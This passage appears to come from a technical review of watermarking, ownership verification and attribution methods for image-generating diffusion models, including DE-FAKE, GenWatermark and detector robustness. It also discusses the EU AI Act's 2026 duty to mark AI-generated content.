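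The guarantee covers only weight changes within that distance, and Qi and colleagues don't report whether ordinary fine-tuning stays inside it. If the noise were spread evenly at their average level of 0.01, a distance of 1.48 would allow a total weight change of only about 0.015. The statistical test behind the guarantee uses a 5% significance level, which is much looser than one in a million.

The mark survived 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on each of four datasets, with at least 99.1% of pictures passing the one-in-a-million threshold. SleeperMark's pass rate was at least 98.4%, while WatermarkDM's fell to zero on all four.

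The larger limitation is that adding noise to the weights requires a copy of them, which Qi and colleagues assume a trusted authority can obtain. They say that an owner with only query access can still use the method without noise or a guarantee, and that it remains highly effective. This is true for ordinary fine-tuning but not for weight changes designed to defeat the mark. In their tests of such changes, the version without noise detected nothing even at the smallest change. SleeperMark still passed 99.9% at that level but failed at the largest, where Cert-LAS with noise kept 96.5%.

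### Two directions from 2026

Since the strongest tests already assume access to the weights, an owner might not need to plant a watermark. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) relies on the model's original training instead. The owner keeps some of the training pictures secret. Diffusion models reconstruct pictures they were trained on slightly better than new ones, so a copy of the model should reconstruct the secret pictures unusually well.

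The verifier adds noise to a secret picture at 50 random strengths, has the suspect model reconstruct it in one step each time, and takes the 25th percentile of the errors. A separate network, trained on pictures the model has never seen, predicts how low this score should fall by chance. The difference is too small to prove anything about one picture, but the secret set can contain thousands. With 5,000 pictures and a 1% chance of a false hit on each, an unrelated model should produce about 50 hits. Around 90 would meet the one-in-a-million significance level that Jiang and colleagues require. The suspect model must also differ clearly from public reference models.

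The method doesn't change the owner's model, so it doesn't reduce picture quality. Jiang and colleagues report that the evidence stays stable under fine-tuning. But the verifier needs full access to both models, and the guarantee doesn't cover a thief who trains a new model from scratch. An owner who used only public pictures would have no secret set.

*Beyond Semantic Prompts*, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also uses special words, but for a different purpose. A customer of an image service types an ordinary description, and the provider's server adds the special words. For a subscriber, the server adds a trigger word and a series of words that encode a 48-bit user number, and the model produces a clear image with that number hidden in it. For a trial user, the server adds only the trigger word, and the model produces a blurred preview. A prompt without any special words produces a black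 image.

The 2023 paper favored a trigger that the tokenizer splits into fragments. Shi and colleagues instead give each special word its own token, whose numerical representation the model learns during training. The server adds these words where the customer can't see them, so it doesn't matter how odd they look.

Their threat model covers customers who want better pictures than they paid for and outsiders who try to remove the hidden number, but not a rival who has stolen the weights. The blurring and blacking out happen in the image decoder, and Wang and colleagues had found that Stable Signature, which also relies on the decoder, is highly vulnerable when the decoder changes. The hidden number identifies the customer who requested a picture, not the owner of the model that drew it.

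## Tracing generated images, from DE-FAKE in 2022 to the EU marking duty in 2026

NaiveWM and FixedWM leave ordinary pictures unmarked, so they cannot help a newspaper find out which model made a suspicious picture it has received.

Proof of ownership doesn't answer the newspaper's question indirectly either. Even if an owner has shown that a service runs on a stolen copy, the picture could still come from that service, the owner's own website, an unrelated model or a camera. The newspaper would need separate evidence, such as the service's logs, to connect the picture to the service. That evidence would already show where the picture came from, and the trigger test would add only whose model the service had copied.

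Attribution means tracing an image to the model that generated it or to that model's training images. Zhang's group has worked on both, using methods that have little in common with trigger-based ones.

### Traces that models leave by accident

Image generators leave faint, unintended regularities in their pictures. In *DE-FAKE*, Sha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to recognise them. Zhang is the last author of the paper, which appeared at the security conference CCS in 2023.

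DE-FAKE used the captions of 20,000 MS COCO photographs to generate images with Stable Diffusion, the earlier Latent Diffusion, and OpenAI's GLIDE. A classifier then learned to sort the 80,000 real and generated pictures into four groups, one for the photographs and one for each model.

One version of the classifier takes only the image as input, while a hybrid version also takes the prompt. The hybrid passes both through CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers, and a small network classifies the image from those lists. People who find an image online rarely have its prompt, so Sha and colleagues also tried captions generated by BLIP, an image-captioning model, in place of prompts. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

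| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, MS COCO prompts | Accuracy, Flickr30k prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| Picture and original prompt | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Picture and BLIP caption | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The training data contained no prompts from Flickr30k, a second collection of captioned photographs, so the classifier works on new prompts. New models are harder because it can only choose among the sources it has learned. Sha and colleagues therefore added a rule that labels a picture "unseen" when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, which worked best at 0.9. The rule puts all unknown models into one group, and Sha and colleagues tested it on only one unknown model, an open re-implementation of DALL·E 2.

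Sha and colleagues say prompts help because a generated picture shows little beyond what its prompt describes, while a photograph shows much that its caption leaves out. This is a good reason to expect prompts to help separate real pictures from generated ones, but it is less clear why they should help tell one model from another. Some of the gain may come from CLIP itself, which had already been trained on a huge number of pictures, whereas the picture-only classifier started from scratch.

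DE-FAKE also describes a simpler detector that only separates real from generated pictures, with Stable Diffusion as the only source of generated pictures in its training. The picture-only version was right 91.3% of the time on Stable Diffusion but only about 52% on the DALL·E 2 re-implementation, where guessing gives 50%. The hybrid scored 95.8% and 90.9%, respectively. On a set of only 100 artworks, both versions were right about 70% of the time, a poor result for the kind of picture artists worry about.

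*DE-FAKE* presents attribution as a way to hold a model's owner responsible for its misuse. That could work for a closed service that keeps records of its users, but it works less well for Stable Diffusion, because anybody can download the weights and the classifier identifies only the model, not the person who ran it. A stolen copy would presumably leave the same traces as the original, so the classifier would attribute its images to the victim of the theft.

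### Marking the pictures that a model learns from

In 2022 a Reddit user published a DreamBooth model, fine-tuned on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert, that let anyone generate pictures in her style. In *Generative Watermarking Against Unauthorized Subject-Driven Image Synthesis*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give this as an example of the misuse they want to trace. Their method, GenWatermark, came out in June 2023, a month after NaiveWM and FixedWM. Zhang is again the last author.

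GenWatermark adds a faint pattern to an artist's pictures, which a detector should then find in images generated by a model fine-tuned on them. Other researchers had proposed altering the pictures so that models fail to learn from them, but that also blocks services the artist has chosen to work with. GenWatermark leaves the pictures usable for training. The pattern is hard to preserve because the model generates new scenes instead of copying the originals. When Ma and colleagues tried existing methods for hiding messages in images, they recovered about half the bits correctly, no better than chance.

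GenWatermark has two networks. A generator turns random numbers into a pattern $w$ the size of the picture and adds it to the original $x$ to give the marked picture $x_w$. A detector receives marked and unmarked pictures and estimates the probability $\hat y$ that a picture carries the mark. They train together on the loss

$$L=\alpha\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x_w)-p,\,0\big)-y\log\hat y-(1-y)\log(1-\hat y)$$

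LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look to people. The first term is zero as long as the difference stays below $p$, which Ma and colleagues set at 0.05, so it penalizes the generator only when the pattern becomes too visible. The other terms penalize the detector's wrong answers, with $y=1$ for a marked picture and 0 for an unmarked one. The factor $\alpha$, set at 1, balances invisibility against detection. This stage used 200,000 celebrity photographs and took about six hours on one A100.

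That training doesn't involve a diffusion model, so the generator isn't trained to make a pattern that survives fine-tuning. The second stage compensates by adapting the detector to each artist or person, called the "subject". Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one diffusion model on 30 unmarked pictures of the subject and another on the same 30 pictures with the mark. They then generated 1,000 pictures from each model and trained the detector to tell the two sets apart. The detector learns to recognize what remains of the pattern after fine-tuning, and the generator is left unchanged. This stage takes less than four hours per subject.

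They tested 27 artists, one from each of 27 genres, and four celebrities. For fine-tuning they used DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, which leaves the image model unchanged and learns only a new word for the subject. When the detector had trained on output from the same method and the same prompts, its accuracy averaged more than 98%. When both were unfamiliar, accuracy fell to about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing, and most of the drop came from the change of method.

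An artist who starts marking today has probably already published unmarked work. Accuracy was about 90% when half the pictures were marked and about 80% when a quarter were. Both figures come from the easy setting, where the owner knows the method and the prompts. Ma and colleagues don't report results for the situation an artist would usually face, where most pictures are unmarked and the method is also unknown.

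The mark did little harm to the generated pictures, changing FID by less than 1% on average. It was less effective at telling owners apart. A detector made for Van Gogh separated his marked pictures from those of the other 26 artists with 84.3% accuracy, averaged over the two fine-tuning methods. Heavy JPEG compression brought detection as low as 64.7%, but it also left visible blocks in the pictures.

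### What 74% would mean for an accusation

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often an accusation would be right. Ma and colleagues give no separate false positive rate, so assume that the detector makes both kinds of error equally often. It then flags $s=74\%$ of pictures from models trained on the marked work and $f=26\%$ of all others. If a share $b$ of the pictures under suspicion really come from such models, the chance that a flagged picture does is

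$$P=\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose an artist checks 1,000 suspicious pictures, of which 100 come from a model trained on her marked work. The detector flags 74 of those and 234 of the other 900, so only 24% of the 308 flagged pictures are correctly flagged. If half the pictures came from such a model, 74% would be correctly flagged. Even if the detector misclassified only 2% of each group, about one in six of the pictures it flagged among the original 1,000 would be flagged wrongly.

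Testing many pictures from the same suspect model should help. If the detector flagged 15 out of 20 and its errors were independent, the odds in favour of the accusation would rise by a factor of about 35,000. But pictures from one model share its quirks, and a detector that misclassifies pictures from an unfamiliar fine-tuning method may misclassify all 20 in the same direction. Accuracy also varied considerably between artists.

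Even a perfect detector can show only that a model learned from the artist's marked pictures. She still has to show that it did so without permission, because she gives marked pictures to the services she has authorised, and their output also carries the mark.

Other methods for marking training pictures have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared four of them, though not GenWatermark, across four ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion. DiffusionShield reached at least 96% accuracy in nearly every test, while SIREN stayed between about 52% and 58%. The researchers also found that deliberate removal threatens these marks much more than ordinary image processing does.

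### Detectors meet newer generators

Many newer image generators are multimodal language models, which handle text and pictures in one system and understand complicated prompts better. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Zhang's group, tests whether detectors still recognise these models' pictures. It compares two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five openly available multimodal models, using 2,000 prompts and four detectors, two of them commercial.

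The multimodal models' pictures were generally harder to detect. The detector AIorNot-SigLIP2 recognised more than 81% of the Stable Diffusion pictures made from COCO prompts, but only 60.0% of those from the multimodal model VILA-U and 47.8% from Janus, another multimodal model. DE-FAKE remained accurate on all seven models. However, this comparison measures only the share of generated pictures a detector catches, so a detector that labelled every picture fake, including real photographs, would get a perfect score.

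DE-FAKE's scores improved to above 90% on each of the seven models after Leng and colleagues retrained it from scratch on pictures from all of them. Training it only on Janus pictures gave nearly perfect results for Janus and poor ones for the others, so anyone running a detector has to keep collecting samples from new models.

Longer prompts then undid part of the improvement. Leng and colleagues had GPT-4o add scene details to 1,000 COCO captions. The retrained detector's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.9% on pictures from the multimodal model TokenFlow and from 98.2% to 87.7% on those from VILA-U. It stayed near 99.7% for the faster of the two Stable Diffusion versions. Leng and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic pictures, because a model that understands a detailed description can follow it. These results are for telling generated pictures from real ones, which is easier than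 identifying the model that made them.

### The EU's duty to mark

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output. The European Commission (2026) explained the duty in guidelines published that July. Providers must both mark generated images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read and give people who encounter the content a way to detect the mark. The technical solution must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable with other providers' systems, as far as technically feasible.

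The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before the duty began. Under the revised rules, systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and that deadline has now passed. Providers who fail to mark their output risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

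In June, the European Commission published the final version of a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps for meeting the duty. Independent experts wrote the code, as Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that robust ways of marking content remain limited, particularly for text, and that cost alone doesn't exempt a provider from the duty. Marking text has also drawn public argument. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text from its model Claude, and that experts reject claims that such marks make AI writing worse.

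A provider could not meet this duty with NaiveWM or FixedWM, because the law requires a mark in the output and these methods leave ordinary output unmarked. Someone who sees a picture online can't type a trigger into the model that made it, and usually doesn't know which model that was. Publishing the trigger so that everyone could run the test would help thieves erase the watermark.

The Commission's guidelines allow providers to add the mark at the level of the model, so having the watermark in the model's weights is not the obstacle. The guidelines also allow a company that builds on somebody else's model to rely on the mark already there. Stable Signature, which changes the decoder so that every picture carries a hidden code, is the right kind of method, but a provider would still have to offer a detector and meet the quality requirements.

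The duty is also narrower than attribution. The Commission stresses that it covers how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A general "made by AI" mark could therefore be enough. Shi and colleagues go further by hiding customer numbers in pictures, and a provider who wanted to do the same would apparently need a separate justification under data protection law.

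### Marks, metadata and detectors

A content watermark is probably the best single tool for tracing pictures from a cooperative provider. It is part of the image, so it can survive cropping and screenshots, and the provider can measure the detector's false positive rate in advance. But the provider has to add the watermark, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to skip that step or alter the part of the model that adds the mark. People can also forge marks, so a genuine-looking watermark doesn't prove that a particular model made the picture.

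Provenance metadata is stored in the image file alongside the picture. It can record the program used, the date and a list of edits, which is much more than a hidden 48-bit code can hold, and a cryptographic signature can reveal later changes to that record. But the record is lost if somebody takes a screenshot or a website discards it when saving the file. The Commission calls metadata less robust and accepts it alone only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose pictures never leave the car. It encourages online platforms to preserve marks, which would help metadata more than other kinds of marks.

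Detection after the fact, as in DE-FAKE, needs nobody's cooperation, so it is the only one of these methods that can provide any evidence about a picture from a provider who ignores the law, or about one made before marking began. But detectors need regular retraining, and their errors matter more when most of the pictures they check are real. A newspaper could reasonably use a detector to decide which pictures to investigate, but it shouldn't publish an accusation based on the detector's result alone.

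A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is a photograph, because the picture may also come from an open model whose user left the mark out.
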